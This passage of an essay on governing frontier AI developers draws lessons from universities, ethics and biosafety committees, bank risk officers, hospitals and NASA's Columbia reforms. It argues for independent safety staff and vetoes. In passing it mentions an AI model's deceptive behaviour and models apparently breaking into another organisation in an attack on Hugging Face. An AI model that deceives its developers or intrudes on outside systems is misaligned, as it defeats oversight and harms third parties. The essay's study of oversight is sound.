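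The government model has changed since Caputo wrote. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent, and leaves similar protections against dismissal at dozens of other agencies on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. In a separate 5–4 ruling, it let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, keep her job while she fights her dismissal in the lower courts (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

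A private company can still protect its safety staff. The ruling concerns the president's powers under the Constitution, and a company's board can decide whom the chief executive may dismiss. The majority held that officials who use executive power must answer to the president, whom voters elect. That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to a company like OpenAI, whose chief executive is not elected.

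The ruling matters much more for government overseers. Dario Amodei has proposed an agency with power to block dangerous models. It would enforce a law against private companies, which the Court counts as executive power, so a president could probably dismiss its leaders for blocking a model he wanted released. Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before such an agency acts. But the Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

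### Does competition make the structure irrelevant?

One objection to all of these arrangements is that competition decides how companies behave, so even a well-designed structure will last only until it costs the company a lot of money. On this view, frontier models need enormous investment, and investors and suppliers of computing power will favour companies that pursue profit. A developer that keeps sacrificing revenue for safety would therefore fall behind and lose its best staff and its influence.

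The evidence for this objection is fairly strong. Fried and Reiter expect companies without mission guardians to take any profitable opportunity that a guarded company gives up. They also cite a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note that calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders" and concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors in its own filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down on its own.

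But a developer needn't give in to competitive pressure at every launch. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Losing all revenue for six weeks would cost it under $8 billion, about 6% of that reserve, and delaying one model for that long would cost less. A company in that position can afford to wait for a better biology test. It would find it harder to give up a whole line of research for years, particularly with computing commitments that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

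The objection is therefore much stronger against permanent restraint than against a delay. It is also a good argument for rules that bind every developer, since a company loses less by being careful if its rivals have to be careful too. Such rules would still depend on what happens inside each company, because a regulator can't act on a biology result that managers have hidden. Whether managers can hide it depends on who can dismiss the tester who found it.

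## What do universities show about trustees, experts and research safety?

American universities have long put part-time outside trustees, often business executives or lawyers, in legal charge of professors who know far more about their fields than the trustees do. Universities also do dangerous research, some of which can't begin without a committee's approval. They therefore have decades of experience with the problem an AI developer's board now faces.

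### Trustees, presidents and professors

A university's governing board, whose members are called trustees or regents, holds final legal authority. At many private universities the board chooses its own new members, while at public ones the state governor often appoints them. The board hires a president to run the university, and the professors, known collectively as the faculty, make most academic decisions. Americans call this arrangement shared governance.

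The standard description of how universities divide authority is the 1966 *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities*. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) drafted it with two other organisations, one representing universities and the other their governing boards. The *Statement* leaves the final decision with trustees but recommends "appropriate self-limitation". It says the weight of each group's view should depend on the group's responsibility for the matter at hand. Trustees look after the endowment and raise money. The faculty has primary responsibility for the curriculum, for research, and for hiring, promoting and dismissing professors.

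On those academic matters, the board and president should overrule the faculty only in exceptional circumstances. They should then give the faculty their reasons and a chance to reconsider and reply. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, trustees keep formal authority over academic decisions, though professors usually have the real authority.

The statement justifies this by arguing that scholars in a field are the most competent judges of their colleagues' work. That is a good reason to let chemists decide whether a chemist deserves promotion, but a weaker one to let them decide how much danger the neighbours should accept from an experiment. Chemists have no special knowledge of what the neighbours would tolerate, and they may want the experiment to go ahead.

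An AI developer could easily adopt the rule about overruling specialists. In the launch example, the chief executive could still launch on schedule against the testers' advice, but would first have to give them written reasons and hear their reply. The board could later read those reasons and see how often management had rejected its specialists' advice.

The rule is easy to evade, however. The AAUP adopted the statement as policy, but the other two organisations only commended it to their members, and it binds only universities that choose to follow it. Nobody outside the university decides what counts as exceptional. The president is also supposed to make sure that the board hears the faculty's views, including dissenting ones, even when the dispute is with the president. The statement mentions other channels that universities use, such as joint committees and seats for professors on the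 board, which would matter most in such disputes.

### How tenure protects dissent

Tenure protects professors from dismissal. A new professor typically spends up to seven years on probation and then either receives tenure or leaves. The university can dismiss a tenured professor only for a serious cause such as misconduct, or in special circumstances such as a financial emergency. Under the 1966 statement, the faculty makes the first judgement on both tenure and dismissal, and the president and board should normally accept it. A professor who criticises the president therefore depends mainly on colleagues to keep the job.

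Safety researchers at AI companies have no protection comparable to tenure. OpenAI dismissed three of them in 2026. Under a tenure system, the company would first have had to state its charges and defend them, normally before a panel of the researchers' peers, though it might still have won.

Tenure protects a specialist's job without giving them any power over decisions. A tenured biologist at an AI company could denounce a poor biology test without fear of dismissal, but the company could still launch the model. According to the AAUP's *College and University Governance*, American university boards recognised tenure and academic freedom sooner than they adopted shared governance, so they seem to have found job protection easier to accept.

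The main drawback is that universities find it hard to replace people whose knowledge is out of date. Under the 1966 statement, a president may have to solve "problems of obsolescence" while respecting tenure. The same problem would arise much sooner in AI, where an expert on one generation of models could be badly informed about the next.

Probation can also discourage dissent, because candidates for tenure depend for years on the approval of senior academics in their field. If those academics all overlook the same problem, they may give tenure to others who overlook it too.

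Tenure also doesn't protect most of the people who might notice a danger. Only about a quarter of American faculty members have it, and graduate students and laboratory technicians don't. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a study of chemistry laboratories, found that junior researchers may be reluctant to raise safety concerns because they depend on the head of the laboratory for money and for their careers. If an AI developer protected only its senior safety staff, the testers who see a result first could be similarly reluctant to speak up.

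### Do universities do better under distinguished scholars?

Besides using tenure to protect experts from their leaders, a university can appoint an expert as its leader. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, the management researcher Amanda Goodall (2009) examined whether this improves research. She studied 157 heads of 55 British universities and measured each head's standing as a scholar by how often other academics had cited their work. She adjusted for discipline because a leading biologist can have ten times as many citations as a leading social scientist. She measured the universities' performance by official ratings from 1992, 1996 and 2001, in which panels of academics graded each department's research.

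The universities that gained the most top-rated departments between 1992 and 2001 had much more distinguished heads. The heads of the five that improved most had an average citation score of 13.6, compared with 3.1 for the five that improved least. Across the whole sample, a head's score ten points higher in the early 1990s was associated with a gain of about 2.4 more top-rated departments by 2001. The result hardly changed when Goodall controlled for the university's income and the head's age and discipline.

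Goodall tested whether successful universities simply attract distinguished scholars as leaders, and found that universities with strong ratings in 1992 did not have significantly more distinguished heads in 2001. She also found that the universities that improved most weren't just those with the most room to improve. But a board that has already decided to improve its university's research might hire a distinguished scholar and also spend more on laboratories, and these tests can't separate the effects of the two. Goodall acknowledges that she couldn't run the most direct test, which would compare each change of leader with the change in performance that followed.

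Heads' scores in 1996 did not predict how much their universities improved by 2001, which fits poorly with Goodall's other results. She suggests that leaders may need longer than five years to make a difference, but she did find a link over the shorter period from 1992 to 1996.

A second study of lower-level leaders, *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments* (Goodall, McDowell and Singell, 2015), followed 169 chairs of 58 American economics departments and counted the departments' articles in 11 selective journals. When a chair's citations were one standard deviation higher (a common measure of spread), the department's output later rose by half a standard deviation. The benefit shrank at high citation levels. The number of papers a chair had published made no difference once the study took citations into account.

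Selection may be less of a problem here, because many professors don't want to be chair, and departments often have to persuade someone or rotate the post. But the study counted citations as of 2012, years after many of the chairs had taken office. If a department flourished for some other reason, that success might have drawn more attention to its chair's older papers.

Goodall concludes that specialists should lead organisations whose staff are mostly experts. But she measured research success, so her findings don't establish that experts are better at stopping work they would like to see succeed. A distinguished AI researcher might likewise help a developer build better models sooner, which could make the company more dangerous.

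Her interviews with 26 university heads are more relevant to a safety committee. Many told her that professors follow a scholar more readily because a scholar understands their work and has met the same standards. Most of the heads were academics themselves, which gave them a reason to believe this, and none of those from outside academia made the argument about credibility. Still, engineers may accept a six-week delay more easily from someone who can explain what is wrong with their test.

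### Two failures by trustees

On June 10, 2012, the University of Virginia announced that its president, Teresa Sullivan, would step down after less than two years in office. Helen Dragas, who led the board, had gathered support from other members one by one, without a full board meeting to debate the decision. Dragas thought Sullivan was responding too slowly to problems such as the university's finances and the growth of online teaching, but the board's first public explanations were vague.

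Professors declared no confidence in the board, and most of the university's deans called for Sullivan's return. The governor, who appoints the board, warned that he would ask all its members to resign if they didn't settle the matter. On June 26 the board voted unanimously to reinstate her. The episode closely resembles Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI in November 2023, but Virginia's professors had no shares to protect, and no rival employer had offered to hire them all.

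Virginia's board may have been right that the university needed to change faster. But it never set out its case in a form that professors could examine, so its legal power to remove the president didn't help it for long. The trustees found that they needed faculty support to remove a president, much as the 1966 statement recommends that a board and faculty search for a new one together and that the president have the confidence of both.

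The trustees of Pennsylvania State University did too little. In June 2012 a jury convicted Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach, of sexually abusing boys over many years. The trustees had already hired Louis Freeh, a former director of the FBI, to investigate how the university had handled earlier warnings. In his report that July, Freeh concluded that senior officials, including the president, had concealed what they knew. The officials denied it.

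Freeh also blamed the trustees, who had no regular procedure or committee to ensure they heard about major risks to the university. In March 2011 a newspaper reported that a grand jury was investigating Sandusky, and in May the president and the university's lawyer briefed the board. Freeh found that the trustees did not press for details and were unprepared when prosecutors brought charges in November.

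Critics, including the family of the head coach, Joe Paterno, have attacked Freeh's conclusions about what the officials intended. That criticism applies less to his finding about the board, which concerns what the trustees failed to ask for. The trustees could fairly say that officials had not told them about the earlier warnings, but by the spring of 2011 they knew enough to demand more information. An AI company's directors would be in a similar position if they learned from a newspaper that the company's models had broken into another organisation and then accepted a short briefing from the chief executive.

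### Texas gives boards more power

Shared governance depends largely on custom, and a legislature can change it. Texas did so with SB 37, which LegiScan's *TX SB37* (2025) lists as effective September 1, 2025. According to The College Fix's *Education not indoctrination Texas governor signs higher ed reform bill*, the law makes public university boards responsible for hiring administrators and for final approval of the curriculum. Only a board can now create a faculty senate, the elected body through which professors usually express their views. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* also lists training for board members and a new state ombudsman's office to monitor compliance.

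One argument for the law is democratic, since taxpayers help fund these universities and voters elect the governor who appoints the regents, whereas nobody outside the university elects the professors. The training could also help regents understand what they are approving. The argument against the law is that regents who know little about a subject now have the last word on how professors teach it and may use that power for political ends.

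The law is a reminder to AI developers that specialists' authority is insecure if it depends on a board's self-restraint, because whoever appoints the board or writes the rules it follows can take that authority back. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general protects its safety committee more firmly than custom would.

### Ethics boards and the one-way veto

Research on people is subject to much stricter rules. When a federal agency conducts or funds such research, an institutional review board (IRB), or ethics board, must normally approve it first. The main rules are in Title 45, Part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The table lists the most useful ones and how a developer could apply each to a committee that approves AI models.

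| Rule for ethics boards | Possible version for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| At least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist, and someone with no tie to the institution | AI researchers can't fill every seat, and neither can employees |
| A full meeting can't review research unless a non-scientist is present | The committee can't approve a model with only AI researchers in the room |
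| Invited experts may advise but not vote | The testers explain the biology result and then leave the decision to the members |
| Members with a conflict of interest may only supply information | Someone whose bonus depends on the launch can't vote on it |
| The board can suspend work that has caused unexpected serious harm | The committee can withdraw its approval after an incident |
| Minutes record the votes, the reasons for rejecting or changing a study, and any disputes | Auditors and directors can later check how the committee reached its decision |

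The most important rule is that the institution's officials may block research the ethics board has approved, but may not approve research it hasn't. A dean who thinks the board was too cautious can't start the study anyway. Research also can't begin if the board simply doesn't act.

At an AI developer, the chief executive could then cancel or postpone any launch but would need the committee's approval to go ahead. In the launch example, the developer would hold the model back until the committee was satisfied about the biology test. Like any second veto, this would stop more unsafe models but also hold back more harmless ones. OpenAI's safety committee may already have such a power under its unpublished contract.

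The regulations also protect researchers from an overcautious board. A board that rejects a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. For research with minimal risk, the chair or another experienced member can approve a study alone, but only the full board can reject one. A developer could use the same rule for minor model updates, so that a single reviewer could approve an update quickly but couldn't block it alone.

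It is less clear how much the lay member contributes, since one non-scientist on a board of five or more is easy to outvote. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, pointed out in its *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist* that two federal offices define "non-scientist" differently, although their regulations are nearly identical. Requiring a lay member may still be useful because scientists have to explain the risks in words that member can follow.

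These rules would be too narrow for AI. An ethics board protects the people who take part in a study. Under the regulations, it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as risks of the research. Suppose researchers recruit volunteers to test whether a model helps novices plan a dangerous biology experiment. The board would check that the volunteers had given proper consent and would not be harmed. It wouldn't refuse approval because someone might use the results to make a weapon. A developer that gave its own committee an ethics board's powers would also have to give it a much wider remit.

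### Biosafety committees

Biosafety committees come closer to what an AI developer needs, because they also consider people outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires institutions that receive its money for genetic engineering to have one. As of 2024, NIH guidelines required each committee to have at least five members, including at least two who had no connection with the institution and represented the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment.

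The guidelines sort experiments by risk. The lowest-risk work is exempt, and some low-risk experiments can begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee. More dangerous work needs the committee's approval first, and a few kinds also need NIH approval. The committee considers how securely the laboratory can contain the organism. A developer could sort its training runs and evaluations similarly. A small run could begin once researchers gave notice, while a test of a model's hacking skills would need someone to approve the containment first.

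In genetic engineering, too, a review came too late. By 2011 two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one at the University of Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Wisconsin's biosafety committee had approved the work there, but the US government's biosecurity advisers examined the results only when the researchers tried to publish them. The advisers first recommended leaving out important details, then changed their position a few months later after reviewing revised papers. The altered viruses already existed before the advisers saw the results, so no decision about publication could have prevented their creation. A committee that reviews AI models only before release would be in much the same position, because the models would already exist.

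### The accidents at UCLA and Texas Tech

In December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was working with t-butyl lithium, a chemical that ignites in air, when it caught fire. She wasn't wearing a protective coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. About two months earlier, university inspectors had found people in the laboratory working without protective coats, and the laboratory hadn't corrected this. Prosecutors later charged the professor who ran the laboratory with felonies, but he avoided a trial under a 2014 agreement.

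In January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers and injured an eye in an explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* (2011) reports that he was working with a new explosive compound on a project funded by the Department of Homeland Security. The professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams and told some students about it, but nobody had written it down. None of the students investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit. The student and a colleague wanted enough material for a full set of tests, so they made about 10 grams, roughly a hundred times the limit.

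They had found that small amounts didn't explode when wet, and assumed the larger batch wouldn't either. No rule required them to consult a professor first. After breaking up clumps in the compound, the student took off his goggles and walked away. When he came back to stir it once more, it exploded.

The research groups had an earlier warning when a student made 30 grams of an explosive by mistake and a professor immediately divided it into safer amounts. The student who was later injured in the explosion was present, but nobody reported the incident outside the groups. OpenAI's staff also saw signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face.

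Texas Tech's safety inspectors had frequently found violations in its 118 chemistry laboratories and reported them to the professor concerned and the department chair, but often nothing happened. The safety office had no authority to close a laboratory and regarded itself as a consultant. It belonged to the facilities office, which reported to the vice president for administration and finance, while professors answered to their chair, the dean and the provost, the university's chief academic officer. The safety office had no direct route to any senior official who could make a professor follow its recommendations.

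The department chair was a poor substitute because chairs usually run their own laboratories. Some professors resented the inspections and said that safety notices to the chair were "building a case" against them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board described the professors' laboratories as fiefdoms. Academic freedom protects professors who dissent, but it also made it easier for them to resist safety inspectors. An AI developer that made its star researchers hard to dismiss would risk making it easier for them to resist safety oversight too.

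The project's contracts required a committee to approve research on people, laboratory animals or engineered DNA before it began, but not work with explosives. The university had modelled its chemical safety plan on a federal standard concerned mainly with poisons and other health hazards, so the plan barely covered explosions. AI safety frameworks can have similar gaps, and OpenAI's may have had one for the deceptive behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra.

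Texas Tech University's *TTU Action Plan in Response to U.S. Chemical Safety Board Recommendations* reported that an internal investigation had found violations of more than 20 protocols and procedures. Federal investigators put more emphasis on the university itself, where many safety policies didn't exist or weren't enforced. Both accounts can be true, but they lead to different remedies, because retraining the people who broke the rules would not have given the safety office the power to enforce them.

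### Whom should safety inspectors report to?

After the explosion, Texas Tech moved its safety office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research funds and enforces research policy. *Safe Science* later cited a similar arrangement as an example of good practice. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board said more generally that inspectors should report directly to someone with the authority to make improvements.

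This appears to contradict the case for keeping safety staff separate from research, but Texas Tech's safety office was already separate from research management, and professors could ignore it. Inspectors gain little from independence if they can't reach anyone with power over the people they inspect.

The executive's other duties matter too. A university's vice president for research doesn't run the experiments and usually has no personal stake in whether a particular explosive compound works. The executive who oversees OpenAI's safety teams, however, must also deliver research progress. The closest equivalent of Texas Tech's reform would therefore put safety staff under someone who can withhold computing power or stop a training run but isn't judged on how soon the next model is ready.

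Besides changes to reporting lines, the National Research Council wanted universities to consider safety when deciding professors' promotion, tenure and pay. It also wanted them to pay for protective equipment centrally, because a professor who has to buy it out of a research grant has less money left for research. AI companies could similarly base part of a research leader's bonus on how the team handles warnings, and set aside computing power for safety tests so that no team has to give up its own.

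Research funders can also insist on safety. Before the explosion, the Department of Homeland Security left researchers' safety to the university. From 2011 it required the universities it funded through these programmes to identify hazards, supervise students and have independent experts review their safety procedures. A government department or large company that buys AI services could put similar conditions in its contracts.

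It is hard to say how well the university reforms have worked. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2015) reports that Texas Tech set up an online system in 2014 for reporting near misses, which the board accepted as meeting one of its recommendations. But a reporting system can increase the number of known incidents while making laboratories safer. In 2011 the board had preliminary information on 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001, and noted that no national system recorded them all. Without such a system, nobody could reliably compare universities that had changed their reporting lines with those that hadn't.

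### Where the comparison breaks down

Universities compete for grants, students and scientific discoveries, but they aren't racing to sell the same product. After the Texas Tech explosion, every university in the project voluntarily stopped its work with explosives until independent experts had reviewed its procedures. The pause lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. A chemistry department can pause for that long because most of its other work continues. An AI developer that stopped training its main model for ten months could lose customers and staff to competitors, so its safety committee would face far more pressure to approve the work.

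Unlike company directors, trustees also own no shares in the institution they oversee. They may care too much about its reputation, as critics said of Penn State, but a delayed experiment doesn't reduce their wealth. A dangerous AI model could also harm millions of people who never agreed to take part, whereas the accidents at UCLA and Texas Tech injured people in the room.

Ethics boards are also a poor model because researchers often complain that they are slow and defensive. In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), the law professor Carl Schneider argued that the boards do more harm than good by delaying and distorting valuable research. The boards behave this way partly because of their incentives. In 2001 a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and federal officials briefly suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. A board that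 approves a harmful study can therefore cause trouble for the whole university, but if it delays a useful treatment, the patients who would have benefited probably never find out.

The government has since tried to reduce the burden. Under current regulations, many low-risk studies no longer need a yearly review, and most studies that span several American institutions need approval from only one ethics board instead of one at each site. These changes save time, though a single board's mistake can now affect every site.

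An AI release committee would have similar incentives. Some of that caution would be justified where a mistake could kill thousands of people, but for ordinary updates it would mostly waste time. A developer could limit the delay by setting the committee a deadline, as long as a missed deadline sends the case to the board and doesn't count as approval.

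## What do banks, hospitals, aircraft makers and NASA show?

Banks allow a better test of reporting lines than universities do. Listed banks publish who manages their risks, and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 hit them all at about the same time, so economists could compare losses at banks that organised oversight differently. The figures for hospitals are weaker. For aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear plants, the best evidence comes from investigations after something went wrong.

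### How much power the risk officer has

A risk department can restrain a bank's traders only if its head, the chief risk officer, has some power. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), Ellul and Yerramilli measured the power of these officers at 72 large, listed US banking groups between 1994 and 2009. Their index combines six facts, mostly from company filings. Four concern the officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid people there, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee included an independent director who had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

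They measured risk by how far a bank's shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average across banks was 4.7%. When a bank's score on the index rose by one standard deviation, its figure for the next year was about 13% lower, or roughly 4.1%. The difference was only about 5% when they compared banks with one another instead of following each bank over time. Banks that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better profits in the crisis.

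A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, so the officer may have little to do with the lower risk. Following each bank over time rules out lasting differences in culture as the explanation, but a bank's leaders can also become more cautious, and then give the risk officer more power and cut risk at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli believe this happens, but their further tests suggest that it can't explain the whole result.

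The study tested the rival theory that banks appoint risk officers to satisfy their supervisors and leave the real power with the traders. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished careful banks from reckless ones. Outsiders who want to judge an AI developer's risk executive should therefore ask about the executive's rank, pay and access to the board. Most developers' safety frameworks don't mention such an executive.

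The banks whose share prices fell most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions any more than other banks did in the following years. AI developers may react differently to the attack on Hugging Face, but the banks' record is a reason to check whether they do.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at whether a bank's risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive. They could establish this for 85 fairly large US banks, whose shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After allowing for differences such as size and capital, they found that, compared with banks that had neither reporting line, share returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported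 to the board and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

These differences are huge, but they come from very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so a couple of unusual banks could account for much of the result. Aebi and colleagues also had no good way to rule out that other differences between the groups explained it.

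Oddly, banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse than banks whose officer reported to someone lower down, or that had no risk officer. Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives cared more about growth and neglected the officers' warnings. That could explain why reporting to the chief executive didn't help, but it doesn't easily explain why these banks did worse than the others.

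Having a board risk committee did not by itself help banks. By the study's estimates, banks with a committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met about seven times a year. The average committee met four times. The companies that signed the White House accord have so far set a target date for only one meeting of their board committees.

Both studies also measured harm to shareholders. A bank's shares fall when it makes bad loans, so a risk officer who prevents losses protects its shareholders as well as everyone else. An AI developer's shares might fall much less if criminals used its model to hurt strangers.

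### Financial experts on bank boards

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it, though they had performed slightly better than other banks beforehand. This weakens the case for appointing more financial experts to boards, which seemed an obvious remedy after many reformers blamed directors who didn't understand the complicated securities their banks had bought.

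In a 2010 draft by Minton and colleagues, the sample covered between 193 and 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. About a quarter had no financial expert among their independent directors. The researchers counted a director as an expert if they worked in finance, held a financial post at another kind of company, taught a subject such as economics or accounting, or invested professionally. The link between directors' financial expertise and poor share performance in the crisis was most robust among the larger banks. For the whole sample, it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for property loans, mortgage securities and reliance on deposits.

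Other researchers have reached different conclusions. They include Fernandes and Fich (2009) in the United States and two groups in Germany: Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, and Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*.

| Study | Banks | Measure of expertise | Result |
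|---|---|---|---|
| Minton and colleagues | US banks before and during the crisis | Financial experts among independent directors | More risk before the crisis, worse performance in it |
| Aebi and colleagues | 372 US banks, 2007–2008 | Share of directors who had been bank or insurance executives | Share 10 points higher: returns nearly 4 points lower, though not significantly so in every test |
| Fernandes and Fich | 398 US banks, 2006–2007 | Outside directors' financial experience | Better returns, fewer failures, smaller bailouts |
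| Hau and colleagues | 29 large German banks, 2007–2008 | 14 facts about directors' education, finance and management experience | Smaller losses |
| Froneberg and colleagues | 200 German cooperative banks, 2004–2009 | Financial expertise of the supervisory board | More risk, no better performance |

The two studies may disagree partly because they defined expertise differently. According to the 2010 draft, Fernandes and Fich used directors' average years of banking experience. A director with thirty years in banking has probably lived through an earlier crash, while a young fund manager or a professor of accounting may never have dealt with one. The draft also suggests that the two teams studied different banks and controlled for different factors.

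Another possible explanation for the German result is that many of the least competent boards belonged to public-sector banks, which may have made bad investments for reasons that had little to do with who sat on the board. Hau and colleagues argue that competence probably does cause better results, because otherwise successful banks would have no clear reason to pay for more competent boards. But successful banks may find it easier to attract distinguished directors. Most of the later studies that Hau and colleagues review also measured profits, and high profits were a poor guide to safety before 2007.

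Germany has tried to require expertise by law. Since 2009 its financial supervisor has been able to check directors' qualifications, but has rejected very few candidates. When Hau and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023 at the 17 surviving banks, the scores had risen only slightly. A rule requiring frontier developers to appoint "qualified" directors could have as little effect if nobody were willing to reject a candidate.

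### Physicians who run hospitals

In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) recorded whether the chief executives of the 100 highest-ranked US hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care) had trained as doctors. Hospitals run by physicians scored 8 to 9 points higher out of 100 in the 2009 *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Among cancer hospitals, those run by physicians averaged 31.6 and the others 23.6.

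The comparison covers a single year, so, as Goodall acknowledges, it can't establish whether physicians improved the hospitals they led or good hospitals were more likely to choose physicians as leaders. Part of each score also came from a survey of doctors about hospitals' reputations, and doctors may think more highly of hospitals run by other doctors. Patient safety as a separate item counted for only 5% of the score, although death rates counted for much more.

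Later work partly supports her. Tasi, Keswani and Bozic (2019) compared the 115 largest US hospitals and again found higher quality ratings at those led by physicians, but no difference in financial results. In England, Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013) found that hospital trusts with more doctors on their boards received better quality ratings. Their tests gave some evidence that this wasn't simply because successful hospitals attracted more doctors to their boards.

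Janke, Propper and Sadun (2018) had more discouraging findings. They followed chief executives who moved between English public hospitals and found little evidence that individual chief executives changed how the hospitals performed. If chief executives make little difference, their professional training can't matter much either, at least in a public system that leaves managers little freedom.

### Knowing a business and knowing its dangers

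The hospital results look better for experts than the bank results, perhaps because a hospital's main business is keeping patients alive. A doctor who knows how to treat heart disease also knows a lot about how treatment can kill patients. But a banker can be very good at making money from mortgage securities without having thought much about what happens if house prices fall everywhere at once.

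Expert directors may also have understood the danger and accepted it. In a 2011 summary, Minton and colleagues suggest that financial experts with a duty to shareholders knew that shareholders tend to gain from risk. Shareholders keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, but can lose no more than their investment when it fails, and governments often cover part of the rest. Their other explanation is that familiarity made experts more comfortable with complex investments. They found no evidence that powerful chief executives had chosen the experts to approve risky plans without question.

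An AI developer has both kinds of problem. A distinguished AI researcher on the board might understand better than anyone how a model could help someone make a weapon, and still favour releasing it because customers want it. OpenAI's rule that directors must disregard shareholders' interests in safety decisions addresses this commercial incentive, but it can't do much to reduce a researcher's confidence in familiar technology.

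### The dropped rule on cybersecurity expertise

In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that listed companies disclose to investors which directors, if any, had expertise in cybersecurity. Companies already had to disclose whether their audit committee included a financial expert. The SEC had to decide in 2023 whether to adopt the proposal.

Supporters argued that investors would find the information useful, and that a director who understood attacks could challenge the company's head of security. Opponents expected the disclosure to become a requirement in practice, because few companies would want to admit that they had no such director. There weren't enough qualified people for all the boards. A board might also give a seat to a specialist who had little to contribute on other subjects, and the other directors might then leave cybersecurity to that person.

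The SEC dropped the proposal in its final rule of July 2023. It accepted that designing and running cybersecurity is mainly managers' work, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee it, as they do other technical subjects. Companies must still describe how the board oversees cyber risk and what expertise the responsible managers have.

That reasoning works well where a board can compare the company's defences with established practice and hire any of several competent firms to test them. It works less well for frontier AI, where most of the specialists work for the developers and there is no agreement on what a good test is. But the opponents' worry about deference does apply to frontier AI, because OpenAI's safety committee depended on a single AI researcher for two years.

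### Columbia and the safety staff who depended on the programme

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers who suspected damage tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests.

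NASA had plenty of safety staff, but in its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board said they were passive during the flight and didn't help engineers who wanted to raise concerns. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it, so its managers had a say in how much checking took place. NASA normally required proof that the shuttle was safe, but the engineers had to prove it was unsafe, which they couldn't do without pictures of the wing.

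The same thing could happen to the testers in the biology example if they have to prove within ten days that the model is dangerous in order to stop the launch. They need six weeks to get the evidence, and the person who wants to launch decides whether they get that long.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for costs or schedules. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical requirements. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The power to classify events was important because managers had come to see foam coming off the tank as a maintenance problem, even though NASA's requirements did not allow it. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier flights with usable pictures.

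NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who appointed senior engineers to exercise it for particular systems. It later moved most of the work to the engineering departments of its field centres, which were separate from the programme managers. NASA also set up an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests when someone had doubts about a project.

The new arrangement faced a serious test in June 2006. Foam had again come off the tank on the first flight after the accident, though it missed the shuttle. Before the second, both the chief engineer and the head of safety recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned some of the remaining foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them but decided to launch anyway, and the flight went well. The two men had recorded their objections but had not fought the decision, because a crew with a damaged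 shuttle could have waited at the International Space Station for rescue.

The safety officials could therefore speak up without fear. They had no veto, but the person in charge could overrule them only in the open. OpenAI's chief executive can similarly overrule the company's safety advisers, though the head of NASA is a public official who must answer to Congress.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 more safe flights was about two in three. NASA had also changed the tank, inspected the shuttle in orbit and prepared rescue missions, which could also have made flights safer.

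### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

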